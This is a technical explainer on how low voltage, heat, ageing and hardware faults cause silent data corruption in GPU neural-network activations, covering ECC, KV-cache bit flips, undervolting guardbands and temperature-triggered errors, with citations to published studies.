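# Hardware faults, voltage, temperature and ageing as threats to neural network activations in GPUs

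## Activations in a GPU and what makes an error silent

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that carries out many thousands of simple calculations at once, and most large neural networks run on GPUs. A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them with weights, which are numbers the network learned during training, and passes the results on. The numbers that pass from layer to layer are the network's activations, also called feature maps in networks that process images. A network computes new activations for every input, and most last only a fraction of a second.

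The physical circuits that perform these computations sometimes produce wrong results, which can be caused by low supply voltage, heat, wear, radiation or a deliberate attack. Engineers call an error silent data corruption (SDC) when the hardware neither corrects nor reports it. Meta (2025) reports about one SDC fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for radiation-induced bit flips, which the industry had learned to limit. It adds that SDC faults depend on a device's voltage, frequency, temperature and stage of life. Meta gives no time span for the SDC figure and does not separate GPUs from other accelerators, so the figure is only a rough indication of scale.

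A faulty device does not necessarily make a model misbehave. How far a wrong number spreads depends first on where in the chip it arises.

### The path through the chip

Layers do most of their work as matrix multiplications. Kosaian and Rashmi (2021), in *Arithmetic-Intensity-Guided Fault Tolerance for Neural Network Inference on GPUs*, write a layer as $C = AB$, where matrix $A$ holds the incoming activations, $B$ the weights and $C$ the outputs. Each output is a sum of products:

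$$C_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} A_{ik} B_{kj}$$

In a language model, each row of $A$ typically belongs to one token (a word or piece of a word). If an activation $A_{ik}$ is wrong before the multiplication starts, it enters every sum in row $i$, so every output for that token can be wrong. A wrong weight $B_{kj}$ corrupts column $j$ of the output, across all the tokens in the batch. An error in the summation corrupts only one output, until the next layer uses that output and spreads the error along a row.

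NVIDIA's white paper on the H100, a data-centre GPU from 2022, gives the size of each memory an activation passes through. An activation from the previous layer sits in main memory, up to 80 GB of stacked memory chips (HBM) next to the processor. When the next layer starts, the hardware copies it into L2, a 50 MB cache shared by the whole GPU, and then into a 256 KB block of faster memory inside one of 132 processing units. From there it moves into registers, the small stores that feed the arithmetic circuits (another 256 KB per processing unit). The circuits that matter most here are the tensor cores, four per unit, which multiply small matrices and add up the products.

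In the operation that Kosaian and Rashmi describe, 32 threads together multiply a 16 × 8 piece of $A$ by an 8 × 8 piece of $B$. Each thread supplies four activations and two weights and gets back four partial sums. The program repeats this step along the whole row and keeps a running total, called the accumulator. Once the total is complete, the layer usually applies a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result goes back to memory, and the next layer reads it as an entry of its own matrix $A$.

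Most of the storage along this path has an error-correcting code (ECC), extra bits that the hardware computes when it writes data and checks when it reads them back. The usual code, SECDED (single-error-correct, double-error-detect), repairs one flipped bit in a protected word. It can detect two flips but not repair them, which engineers call a detected unrecoverable error (DUE). With three or more flips, the code may "correct" the word to another wrong value, causing an SDC. *GPUThor* (2026), a paper on attackers who produce such flips by hammering memory rows, reports that NVIDIA's workstation cards use one byte of code for every 16 bytes of data.

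On the H100, NVIDIA lists SECDED for main memory, the L2 and L1 caches and the register files, all of which store numbers. In *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic*, Napolean, Srivastava and Periathambi (2026) point out that the H100's tensor-core accumulators, which they studied with 8-bit integer networks, have neither ECC nor parity (a single check bit). If a bit of the sum flips in an accumulator, the chip writes the wrong sum out through its protected caches as if it were valid. ECC on the registers doesn't catch the error, because the hardware computes the check bits from a number that is already wrong.

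Memory is better protected than arithmetic because protecting it takes less hardware. A memory needs only a few extra bits per word, whereas protecting arithmetic typically means building the circuit twice and comparing the results, as Kosaian and Rashmi note. Communication paths can also lack protection.

Evidence from production machines is consistent with this. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 GPUs with confirmed silent errors from ByteDance's production clusters. Their memory had ECC and was not the source of the corruption. But these GPUs had lasting defects, so they are weak evidence about one-off events such as radiation strikes.

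Where ECC is on, it turns many silent errors into corrected or reported ones. *Experimental Findings on the Sources of Detected Unrecoverable Errors in GPUs* (2021) reports tests of GPUs in a particle beam. On Kepler, an old NVIDIA design, the average SDC rate was up to 21 times higher with ECC off, while switching ECC on raised the number of DUEs. Some silent errors get past ECC even without an attacker, because a single particle can flip several memory bits. *Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM* proposes codes that would cut the SDC risk by up to five orders of magnitude compared with SECDED. Many cards that use cheaper graphics memory (GDDR) come with ECC switched off, which leaves activations unprotected even while they are stored.

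### How long a wrong value lasts

An ordinary activation serves one input. If a bit flips in it, one answer may come out wrong and the next input starts clean.

Language models keep some activations for longer. To produce each new token, the model uses two sets of activations, called keys and values, from all the earlier tokens. The serving software stores these in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them each time. A flipped bit in the cache can therefore affect every later token of a conversation.

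An error can also outlast the conversation. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, studied vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models. When many requests begin with the same text, such as an operator's standing instructions, vLLM keeps one physical copy of the cache for that text, which they all read. It computes each block of 16 tokens once, never rewrites a full block and does not check it for damage. Yamamoto and Matsuura used software to flip single bits in such blocks and found that the effect did not fade over 100 successive requests. Requests with a different opening were unaffected. A block in constant use may never leave the cache, so the number of changed answers grows with traffic.

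A weight stays in memory until someone reloads the model, and it is used to process every user's input, so by this measure a flipped weight is the worst of the three. But an operator can check the weights in memory against a checksum computed once from the correct copy on disk. Activations have no stored correct copy, so checking one requires repeating at least part of the calculation.

### How wrong one flipped bit makes a number

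GPUs hold most activations in floating point, a binary version of scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, the exponent bits give the scale as a power of two, and the mantissa bits give the fine value. For an ordinary nonzero number,

$$\text{value} = (-1)^{s} \times 1.m \times 2^{\,e-\text{bias}}$$

where $s$ is the sign bit, $m$ the mantissa, read as binary digits after the point, and $e$ the stored exponent. The bias is a fixed offset that lets the format express small numbers as well as large ones.

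FP32 uses 32 bits, with 8 for the exponent and 23 for the mantissa. FP16 uses 16 bits, with 5 for the exponent and 10 for the mantissa. BF16, the usual format for the KV cache, also uses 16 bits, but has 8 for the exponent and 7 for the mantissa, which gives it the range of FP32 with much less precision. Tensor cores commonly take FP16 or BF16 inputs and keep the running total in FP32.

The number 0.75 is $1.5 \times 2^{-1}$. FP16 has a bias of 15, so the stored exponent is 14, or 01110 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit changes this to 11110, or 30, and the value becomes $1.5 \times 2^{15} = 49{,}152$. BF16 and FP32 have a bias of 127, so the same flip changes the stored exponent from 126 to 254. The table gives the result of flipping one bit of 0.75 at several positions.

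| Bit flipped in 0.75 | FP32 | FP16 | BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest mantissa bit | 0.75000006 | 0.7505 | 0.7539 |
| Highest mantissa bit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sign bit | −0.75 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | $4.1 \times 10^{-20}$ | 0.0029 | $4.1 \times 10^{-20}$ |
| Top exponent bit | $2.6 \times 10^{38}$ | 49,152 | $2.6 \times 10^{38}$ |

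The effect of a flip also depends on the starting value. In all three formats, the top exponent bit of any number smaller than 2 in size is 0, and flipping it makes the number much larger. If the number is between 1 and 2, the flip produces a special value instead. For example, 1.0 becomes infinity and 1.5 becomes NaN ("not a number"), which turns almost any sum or product it enters into NaN. For numbers of size 2 and above, the bit is already 1, and flipping it makes them much smaller.

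### What can become of a fault

A fault is a physical misbehaviour of a circuit, and it does not always produce a wrong number. A transient fault occurs once, for example when a particle strikes. A permanent fault is always present. An intermittent fault recurs under certain conditions. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) lists temperature, workload and power fluctuations among these conditions. Usage varies, and Meta classifies load-dependent faults as "transient errors", although they are intermittent by these definitions.

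The short life of an activation limits the damage from a transient fault, because the error ends when the wrong activation disappears. But a permanent or intermittent fault in an arithmetic unit can produce new wrong activations for as long as the chip stays in service.

Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, ran small test programs on a gate-level model of a data-centre GPU, each time with one signal permanently fixed at 0 or 1. If a program ran for more than twice its normal time, they counted a hang. If the hardware raised an exception, they counted a DUE. Otherwise they compared the memory with that of a fault-free run. They counted any difference as an SDC, and if there was none, they counted the fault as masked, meaning that its effect had disappeared. This large simulation produced about 25,000 SDCs and 28,000 DUEs or hangs, so nearly half of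 the faults that were not masked were silent.

That ratio covers only faults the team injected, excluding those the test programs could not trigger, so it does not measure how often a working chip fails. It also describes memory after one small program. A neural network runs a great many such programs in sequence, and an error that counts as an SDC in one of them can still disappear before the network produces its output. ReLU, for example, turns −0.75 into zero, and would do the same if a fault had changed the number to −49,152. Rounding also removes small errors. The 0.75000006 in the table becomes exactly 0.75 again when a program converts it from FP32 to BF16.

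The phrase "fault injection" has two meanings in this literature, which causes some confusion. Security researchers use it for an attack in which an adversary makes real hardware misbehave, while reliability researchers use it for an experiment in which they insert an error themselves to see what follows. Yamamoto and Matsuura use it in both senses in one paper. Their imagined adversary corrupts memory by "hardware fault injection", which they imitate by "software fault injection", using a program to change one number in the cache. They acknowledge that nobody had yet shown that an attacker can hit a chosen cache block. "Fault attack" is the clearer name for the adversary's act and "fault-injection experiment" for the researcher's.

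An experiment of this kind assumes that a fault has happened and that no check caught it. It can show how much damage a given error does, but not how often low voltage or a hot chip would produce that error.

### Five conditions

The claim at issue is that hardware stress silently changes what a model does. For that to happen in a given case, five things have to be true together:

1. The stress causes a fault.
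2. The hardware neither corrects nor reports it.
3. A wrong value reaches an activation.
4. The network does not absorb the error.
5. The output changes and nobody notices.

The probability that all the conditions hold is the product of each condition's probability given that the earlier ones hold. If any factor is near zero, so is the product. But a large fleet performs so many calculations that even a tiny probability may produce a small, steady number of cases. There are examples of each condition failing.

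Even a chip with a known defect may go a long time without a fault. Zheng and colleagues replayed the workloads that had triggered the alarm on the defective GPUs. On some devices every replay produced a wrong result, while on the least affected only $10^{-6}$ percent did, or one in a hundred million. Stress on a healthy chip can likewise cause no fault if the circuits have enough slack.

The second condition was not met in a case from the Delta supercomputer that *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025) describes. Two bits flipped in the main memory of an H100. ECC detected the error, so it was not silent, but could not correct it. The user's job crashed, and recovery took 19 hours, including a reset of the GPU. This may have been an unusually bad case, since according to NVIDIA's guide to memory errors, such errors on these GPUs normally affect only the application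 that encounters them and require no reset.

A fault can also produce a wrong number that isn't an activation. In one of ByteDance's training runs, a GPU miscalculated a remainder while finding which row of a table belonged to a token. The program then tried to read outside the table and crashed, and the error message pointed engineers to code that was correct. If the wrong row number had been within range, the program would have fetched the numbers for a different token, and the error would have entered the activations.

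It is harder to tell whether the network absorbs an error, because the answer depends on what is measured. Altenbernd and colleagues trained a small language model of 60 million parameters for 1,000 steps while flipping bits in the inputs to its matrix multiplications. Flips in exponent bits measurably affected the evaluation loss, a score for how well the model predicts text, but the effects of flips in the mantissa and sign bits could not be distinguished from normal variation. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, flipped either the highest mantissa bit or the sign bit of a single cached value in a trained model. On a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, about 65 percent of the previously correct responses changed, but only about 4 percent became incorrect. Both results can hold because a score averaged over a lot of text can stay the same while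 individual responses change, and a changed response is often still correct.

The fifth condition is in tension with the fourth, because the network is less likely to absorb a larger error but someone is more likely to notice it. In Yamamoto and Matsuura's first study, flips of the upper exponent bits, especially the top one, sometimes made the model produce incoherent or repetitive text, which would alert any reader to the fault. Flips at 13 of the 16 bit positions almost never did this. When they changed the output, it stayed coherent, and a reader without the undisturbed answer for comparison would have had no reason to suspect a fault. In the follow-up, the answers that became wrong mostly kept the required format. They were also largely answers to questions that the undamaged model sometimes gets wrong, so an operator who watched only the outputs would probably attribute the errors to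 the model.

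## Low voltage and errors in GPU arithmetic

Low supply voltage causes errors mainly by making circuits slow. At each tick of a GPU's clock, small storage circuits called flip-flops release their bits into a chain of logic gates, and at the next tick another set of flip-flops records the output. Gates take longer to switch at low voltage. If a result isn't ready by the next tick, the flip-flops record an old or half-finished value.

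Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2026), in *Faults That Fortify*, give the usual approximation for the delay $t_d$ of a gate, together with the condition for correct operation:

$$t_d \propto \frac{V}{(V - V_{th})^{a}}, \qquad t_d \le T_{clk} = \frac{1}{f}$$

Here $V$ is the supply voltage, $V_{th}$ is the threshold voltage at which a transistor begins to conduct, $a$ is a constant between 1 and 2, and $T_{clk}$ is the clock period. In practice the condition applies to the whole path between two sets of flip-flops, but a path slows down by about the same factor as its gates.

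Omidi and colleagues lowered the voltage of an RTX 3090, a consumer GPU from 2020, from 1.031 V to 0.806 V. They give no values for $V_{th}$ and $a$. With 0.35 V and 1.3 as illustrative values, the delay grows by a factor of

$$\frac{0.806 / 0.456^{1.3}}{1.031 / 0.681^{1.3}} \approx \frac{2.24}{1.70} \approx 1.32$$

or about 32 percent. The clock stayed at 1,980 MHz, which gives each path about 505 picoseconds. A path that needs 383 picoseconds at 1.031 V would need the whole period at 0.806 V, and any slower path would fail. Raising the clock frequency has the same effect, as *DRIFT* (2026) points out, because it shortens the period instead of lengthening the delay.

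Whether a slow path causes an error also depends on the numbers being processed. When a circuit adds two numbers, a carry sometimes has to travel through many bit positions and sometimes through none, so the same adder can finish on time for one pair of inputs and too late for another. This is one reason one program can run correctly at a voltage where another fails.

A late bit doesn't trigger an error signal by itself, because the flip-flop still holds an ordinary 0 or 1. Majumdar, Samavatian and colleagues (2021), in *Using Undervolting as an on-Device Defense Against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks*, describe one design that detects late bits, called Razor, in which extra latches on a slightly delayed clock sample the vulnerable paths a second time. According to *Adapting DNNs to Embrace Voltage Scaling Induced Errors via Accumulation-Aware Quantization* (2026), designers who deliberately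 run neural networks below the safe voltage either detect timing errors this way or let them through and rely on the network to tolerate them. Some lower the voltage only in the circuits that compute the least significant bits.

### Guardbands and droops

Manufacturers give a chip more voltage than it usually needs, and engineers call the excess the guardband. *Safe Limits on Voltage Reduction Efficiency in GPUs* (Leng, Buyuktosunoglu and colleagues, 2015) reports a guardband of about 20 percent on several commercial GPUs. *Exceeding Conservative Limits* (Papadimitriou, Chatzidimitriou and colleagues, 2020), a survey that Leng co-wrote, reports that programs on four NVIDIA cards with a normal voltage of 1.09 V ran correctly at voltages 9 to 20 percent lower, depending on the program. About 0.1 V of the margin covered rapid changes in voltage, 0.07 V covered manufacturing differences between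 chips, and 0.02 V covered temperature. These cards are old and have no tensor cores, so the breakdown may not hold for current GPUs. But Omidi and colleagues' 0.806 V is 22 percent below the normal setting, so the margin on their newer card was probably similar in size.

The largest share covers voltage changes because the voltage at the transistors is not quite the voltage that the regulator supplies. The wiring between them has resistance $R$ and inductance $L$, so

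$$V_{chip} = V_{reg} - IR - L\frac{dI}{dt}$$

where $I$ is the current. When many idle circuits start work at once, the current jumps, the last term becomes large, and the chip's voltage briefly dips. Engineers call this a droop. Droops are more dangerous if the voltage is already low. With the same illustrative constants as before, a droop of 0.1 V lengthens delays by about 11 percent at 1.031 V and by about 21 percent at 0.806 V.

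Papadimitriou and colleagues used a simulator to study two sorts of voltage droop in GPUs. Fast droops stay within a small cluster of neighbouring cores, because cores rarely start work at exactly the same time. Slower droops can cover the whole chip, because the cores all run the same program and tend to stall and resume at about the same time, for example when they wait for data from memory. Within a single core, the register file contributed most to large droops. The register file also holds activations and weights before they are multiplied, so a neural network's heavy data traffic is the sort of load that causes droops, although the researchers did not test tensor cores.

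Leng, Zu and Reddi (2015) saw large voltage droops as the main obstacle to removing the guardband. Srinivas, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Verification of Fast Voltage Droop Correction Circuits*, write that droops are a key limit on clock frequency now that manufacturers shrink guardbands to save energy. They built a test chip that adjusts its clock when the voltage dips. This is difficult partly because a dip that begins just as the detector takes its sample can leave the detector stuck for a moment between 0 and 1.

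Power swings in large training clusters are a separate problem, though they also involve sudden changes in load. During training, thousands of GPUs compute together and then wait together while they exchange results. Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026) report in *EasyRider* that GPU power can swing from peak to idle within milliseconds. For an H100, *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) puts idle power at about 100 W and the design limit at 700 W, with swings that repeat at intervals of one second to tens of seconds. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to run dummy calculations on the GPUs during the waits to keep the total load level.

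These papers are about risks to the electricity supply, such as damage to transformers and generators, and are not evidence of arithmetic errors. A millisecond is about two million clock cycles, which gives a voltage regulator plenty of time to respond. The chip's voltage could still droop quickly each time the GPU resumes work, but the guardband is meant to cover this.

A healthy GPU at its factory settings should therefore make few errors of this kind. The risk arises when something removes the margin. Ageing raises $V_{th}$, and an attacker may lower the voltage. Some owners also lower it to save power, since switching power falls with the square of the voltage.

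An owner who undervolts a GPU has to guess how far is safe, because the limit varies by program and a setting that passes one stress test may fail on the next workload. Papadimitriou and colleagues describe a method that predicts the lowest safe voltage for each program from the GPU's activity counters. Its predictions were within 3 percent for the programs used to fit it, but the researchers warn that it could be further off for new programs and crash the system, so they added a recovery mechanism. Operators of Linux servers may find it harder to lower the voltage too far. *Improving Energy Saving of One-sided Matrix Decompositions on CPU-GPU Heterogeneous Systems* (2023) reports that the Linux driver for its test GPU did not allow direct control or monitoring of the core voltage, while earlier studies had used a Windows driver that did.

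### What an undervolted GPU gets wrong

Guardband measurements find the voltage at which programs stop running correctly, but they don't show how the results are wrong. To find out, Omidi and colleagues multiplied two tensors (arrays of numbers) a billion times on the RTX 3090 at normal voltage and again at the lowest stable voltage, then compared the 32-bit floating-point results bit by bit. Nearly all the flipped bits were in the mantissa, with far fewer in the exponent.

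The mantissa holds 23 of the 32 bits, so flips at random positions would land there 72 percent of the time. Omidi and colleagues found nearly all of the flips there, so the mantissa's size explains only part of the result. A plausible reason for the rest is that the mantissas need a full 24-bit multiplication, with long carry chains, while the exponents need only a short addition. Omidi and colleagues do not test this explanation or say whether the multiplications ran on the tensor cores.

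An error in the mantissa changes a number by at most half its size, and usually by much less. This is consistent with the paper's next finding, that a trained model classified images almost as accurately at low voltage as at normal voltage. The paper concludes that single faults are too small to change a prediction, but its evidence doesn't fully support this because it compares only overall accuracy, not individual predictions.

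Omidi and colleagues mainly studied training at low voltage. They trained three image classifiers, LeNet, VGG-6 and MobileNetV3, on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). They trained each at normal voltage and again with the GPU at low voltage for the entire run, using the same random seed, starting weights and settings. VGG-6 needed 0.837 V to train reliably, and the other two needed 0.806 V. They then ran all the models at normal voltage and tested them on adversarial inputs, images that an attacker has altered slightly to cause a wrong classification. The attack, projected gradient descent, changes an image in 100 small steps, each in the direction that most increases the model's error.

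The models trained at low voltage kept more of their accuracy under attack, on both datasets and for all three networks. The gap widened as the attack grew stronger. The same happened when both versions were also trained on adversarial images, which is among the strongest known defences. The gain was smaller for MobileNetV3, the deepest of the three. Omidi and colleagues suggest that random errors in every calculation act like the noise engineers sometimes deliberately add during training, which can keep a network from relying on fragile details of the images.

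It's an interesting result, but the evidence for this explanation is thin.

Omidi and colleagues lowered the voltage step by step and kept the lowest setting at which training reliably finished. A setting that often produced large errors, such as flips in high exponent bits, would probably have crashed the run or ruined the training, so they would have rejected it. The finding that errors are small therefore applies to settings that had already passed a stability test. It gives little evidence about a GPU whose voltage accidentally drops below such a setting.

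They also call the errors "small, stochastic, and unbiased". Unbiased errors average out to zero, but the paper reports only counts of flips in each direction at each bit position, not an average error. The errors may not be unbiased, because a late signal leaves a flip-flop with an old or unfinished value, so the error depends on the data and on which paths in that chip are slow. According to Majumdar and colleagues, undervolting errors differ from chip to chip but recur in the same places within one chip. Such errors could repeatedly push a calculation in the same direction.

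The robustness gain needs to be replicated. The paper doesn't report how many seeds the researchers tried or how much the results vary between runs at the same voltage. GPU training often gives slightly different results even with a fixed seed, because parallel sums can run in a different order. Several runs at each of several voltages would help test whether hardware errors cause the gain. If they do, the gain should grow as the voltage falls, and software noise of the same size should reproduce it. The reported power savings may have been calculated rather than measured. The square of the voltage ratio alone predicts savings of 38.9 and 34.1 percent, and the paper reports 38.8 and 33.9 percent.

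The networks are tiny by current standards, and small errors can easily leave a choice among ten classes unchanged. In the KV-cache experiments in the previous section, flipping one chosen bit often changed a language model's response, so it isn't safe to assume that mantissa errors never affect a model's output.

### FPGAs and on-chip memory

Experiments on other hardware have had much worse results. Many use field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the user can configure, because the voltage of each part is easy to control. In *An Experimental Study of Reduced-Voltage Operation in Modern FPGAs*, Salami, Onural and colleagues (2020) ran five image classifiers on three identical boards with a normal voltage of 850 mV. On average, nothing went wrong down to 570 mV. Below that, accuracy fell quickly, and at about 540 mV it was no better than random guessing. At still lower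 voltages, the chip stopped responding.

Salami and colleagues also showed that slow circuits caused the loss of accuracy. Accuracy recovered when they reduced the clock from 333 MHz to 250 MHz at 560 mV, or to 200 MHz at 540 mV. The lowest safe voltage varied by 31 mV between boards of the same model. That is about the same as the drop in voltage that takes a board from full accuracy to random guessing, so a voltage that is safe for one board could make another useless.

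In memory, low voltage can flip bits that are already stored. Papadimitriou and colleagues report up to 652 faulty bits per megabit in the on-chip memory of one FPGA at the lowest voltage at which it still worked. Two samples of another FPGA model had 254 and 60. *MoRS* (Yüksel, Salami and colleagues, 2021) found that such faults cluster and mostly stay in the same place from run to run. When the faults were applied to LeNet's stored 8-bit weights, accuracy fell to 14 percent at the lowest voltage, close to the 10 percent expected from guessing digits. A 4-bit version still reached 60 percent. Papadimitriou and colleagues also kept a digit classifier's weights in undervolted memory, and its accuracy fell by only a little more than 3 percent, so the damage seems to depend heavily on how the weights are encoded and where they are stored.

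Givaki, Salami and colleagues (2020), in *On the Resilience of Deep Learning for Reduced-voltage FPGAs*, used the measured fault positions to simulate training with errors in the inputs, weights and intermediate values. The networks still learned, but took about 10 percent more steps on average to reach the same accuracy. In the worst case, the number of steps rose 39 percent, from 43,800 to 61,000.

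Lowering the voltage too far also causes errors in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the main memory of data-centre GPUs. *Understanding Power Consumption and Reliability of High-Bandwidth Memory with Voltage Underscaling* (2021) reports that in tests on real HBM chips, bits began to flip once the voltage had fallen by more than 19 percent.

| Hardware | Safe reduction in voltage | What happens below it |
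|---|---|---|
| Four older NVIDIA GPUs | 9–20% | Programs stop running correctly |
| FPGA logic | 33% on average | Accuracy falls to random guessing within 30 mV |
| FPGA on-chip memory | 39% on average | Stored bits flip, mostly in fixed places |
| HBM | 19% | Stored bits flip |

Although the physics is the same on both chips, the RTX 3090 did much better than the FPGA, probably in part because the researchers lowered the voltage to different points. Salami and colleagues deliberately explored the range in which the FPGA still ran but gave wrong answers, while Omidi and colleagues stopped at the last stable setting. A GPU may also have a smaller range of this kind. On the FPGA board, the processor that managed the work was separate from the undervolted logic. In a GPU, the circuits that fetch instructions and compute memory addresses normally share a supply with the arithmetic, so undervolting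 slows them too, and their errors tend to crash the program. If the crash comes soon after the first wrong sums, the voltage range that could produce severe silent errors is narrow. This is an inference, which could be tested directly by counting arithmetic errors on a GPU at each voltage step down to the crash.

The severity of low-voltage errors also depends on the number format. The FPGA classifiers used 8-bit integers, in which the top bits are worth the most and carries reach them last. In *CREATE*, Xie, Wan and colleagues (2026) simulated the timing of an integer accelerator with 24-bit accumulators and found that low voltage mostly flipped the higher bits. Flipping the top bit changes the total by about 8.4 million, while the largest product of two 8-bit numbers is 16,384. In floating-point multiplication, the slow part is probably the mantissa, where a flip does limited damage. Errors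 in the 8-bit integer arithmetic that many deployed models use may therefore be more severe than the mild ones Omidi and colleagues saw in 32-bit floating point.

Errors in stored weights also last longer than errors in a single sum, and a weak memory cell can damage the next weight stored in it.

Neural networks differ greatly in the error rate they can tolerate, so no single voltage below the guardband is safe for them in general. Xie and colleagues flipped random bits in the results of matrix multiplications in an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. The language model that plans the agent's tasks began to fail at about two flips per hundred million bits. The smaller network that controls its movements began to fail only at about one per ten thousand, a rate 5,000 times higher.

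### Undervolting as a defence

Majumdar and colleagues proposed using these errors when a model classifies images, rather than during training. An adversarial image depends on a delicate adjustment to the network's calculations, so a few random errors are more likely to change its classification than that of an ordinary image. Their system lowers the voltage slightly below the safe limit. The simpler version accepts the resulting answer, which was correct for 50 to 55 percent of adversarial images on average. The other version also classifies the image without errors and raises an alarm if the two answers differ. It caught 77 percent of adversarial images on the DenseNet network and 90 percent on VGG16, averaged over ten attacks.

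The errors this defence relies on also make the model misclassify some ordinary images. To reduce this, Majumdar and colleagues briefly retrain the model on each device with that device's errors present. The defence also requires measuring each chip's safe limit, because the limit varies between chips. Majumdar and colleagues tested the defence on an FPGA and in software, but not on a GPU. It needs errors large enough to change a classification, and Omidi and colleagues found that accuracy hardly changed at the RTX 3090's lowest stable voltage. On such a card the defence would probably have little effect unless its owner accepted a voltage at which the GPU might crash.

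## Temperature as a trigger of errors

Heat changes how fast a chip's transistors switch, drains the charge that main memory uses to store bits, and speeds up wear. The first two effects disappear when the chip cools, but the wear is permanent.

### Speed, charge and wear

Heat changes two properties of a transistor that pull its speed in opposite directions. Electrons move less easily through hot silicon, which slows switching, but the threshold voltage $V_{th}$ also falls, which speeds it up. Adding the electrons' mobility $\mu$ to the delay formula of the previous section gives

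$$t_d \propto \frac{V}{\mu(T)\,\bigl(V - V_{th}(T)\bigr)^{a}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature. When the supply voltage is far above the threshold, a small fall in $V_{th}$ matters little and the loss of mobility dominates, so the circuit slows down as it warms. When the supply is close to the threshold, the same fall is a large fraction of $V - V_{th}$, and the circuit speeds up. Low-voltage circuits can therefore be slowest when they are cold, which engineers call temperature inversion.

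The table shows the effect of heating a circuit from 25 °C to 85 °C. The values are calculated with the earlier illustrative constants, assuming that mobility is proportional to $T^{-1.5}$, where $T$ is absolute temperature, and that $V_{th}$ falls by 1 mV per degree.

| Supply voltage | Change in delay from 25 °C to 85 °C |
|---|---|
| 1.031 V | 18% longer |
| 0.806 V | 12% longer |
| 0.60 V | Almost none |
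| 0.55 V | 6% shorter |

The crossover in a real chip depends on how the manufacturer builds the transistors. Where inversion occurs, an undervolted chip that runs correctly when warm could make errors just after a cold start.

The manufacturer's guardband has to cover these changes, but they took up only a small part of it in the older GPUs that Papadimitriou and colleagues surveyed. Ordinary heating should therefore rarely make a healthy GPU miscalculate at its factory settings.

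Heat can also cause errors in main memory, which consists of DRAM cells that each store a bit as charge on a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the memory has to refresh every cell (read it and write it back), typically within 64 milliseconds. Charge leaks faster at high temperatures, so memory standards commonly require refreshing twice as often above about 85 °C. If the refresh comes too late, the cell may return the wrong bit, although error-correcting code (ECC) will usually correct or report the error. Registers and caches normally use SRAM, which needs no refresh, so this leakage mainly threatens activations while they are in main memory.

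Engineers usually model wear with the Arrhenius equation, in which the failure rate grows with temperature $T$ as $e^{-E/kT}$, where $E$ is an energy specific to the wear process and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. According to El-Sayed, Stefanovici and colleagues (2012), in *Temperature Management in Data Centers*, such models predict that failures roughly double with every increase of 10 to 15 °C. Their records of hard disks at Google showed a slower, roughly linear rise below 50 °C, so the models may exaggerate the effect at ordinary temperatures, at least for disks.

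### What throttling prevents

When a GPU's measured temperature approaches a set limit, the GPU throttles by lowering its clock frequency, and usually its voltage, to produce less heat. If the temperature still rises too far, the GPU shuts down. Gamers Nexus, a hardware review site, recorded throttling on an NVIDIA Titan V, whose clock dropped as the chip reached 84 °C. Running the fan at full speed raised the clock by about 100 MHz in some tests.

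Throttling is one reason that hot GPUs can be slow. *ClusterBench* (2026) measured the speed of matrix multiplication on 304 air-cooled A100 GPUs and 384 water-cooled H100 GPUs. Hotter A100s tended to be slower. The relationship between temperature and speed was different for the H100s, which had a median temperature of 53 °C. These speed measurements do not show whether the multiplications were correct.

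Throttling protects the chip from damage, and the slower clock gives each circuit more time to finish. But throttling does not check results, and it starts only when the chip reaches a temperature limit that the manufacturer chose for healthy chips. A chip with a weak circuit may start to make errors at a much lower temperature.

### Heat and defective CPUs at Alibaba

The best evidence that temperature triggers errors comes from CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run most server software, not GPUs. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested more than a million CPUs at Alibaba Cloud over 32 months. They ran 633 test programs from the chip manufacturer, found silent errors in 3.61 of every 10,000 processors, and then studied 27 of the faulty processors in detail.

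For each combination of processor and test program, the researchers counted errors per minute and read the temperature from the system's monitoring data. Some test programs heated the processor enough by themselves. For the others, the researchers first ran a separate program to heat the processor to the desired temperature.

On 6 of the 27 processors, the error frequency grew exponentially with temperature. On one of them, it rose a hundredfold, from roughly 0.01 errors per minute at 56 °C to one per minute at 68 °C. This increase is much steeper than the doubling every 10 to 15 degrees in the usual wear models, and it occurred within the processors' permitted temperature range. A small change in delay could explain the increase if the defective circuit was already close to missing its deadline, but Wang and colleagues did not establish the physical cause.

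Some errors appeared only above a certain temperature. On one processor, which idled at about 45 °C, one test failed only above 59 °C, and several days of running it below that temperature produced no errors. Across the faulty processors, errors that needed more heat to appear also occurred less often once the processor was hot enough (correlation −0.83).

These minimum temperatures may not be true thresholds. For the same test on one core of that processor, the plotted error frequency rises from roughly 0.001 per minute at 66 °C to 0.1 at 76 °C, a tenfold increase for every 5 degrees. If the trend continued down to 59 °C, there would be about one error every 17 days, which several days of testing could easily miss. Errors this rare hardly matter to an operator with a single machine, but they would still happen in a large fleet.

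Heat also explained some results that had puzzled the researchers:

- One defective core made errors only when other cores were busy, although the defective part was not shared. The cores shared a cooler, so the busy ones heated the defective one.
- One processor failed a test only if another, more demanding test had run just before and left it hot.
- One processor made fewer errors after an update to the testing software, because the new version was more efficient and produced less heat.

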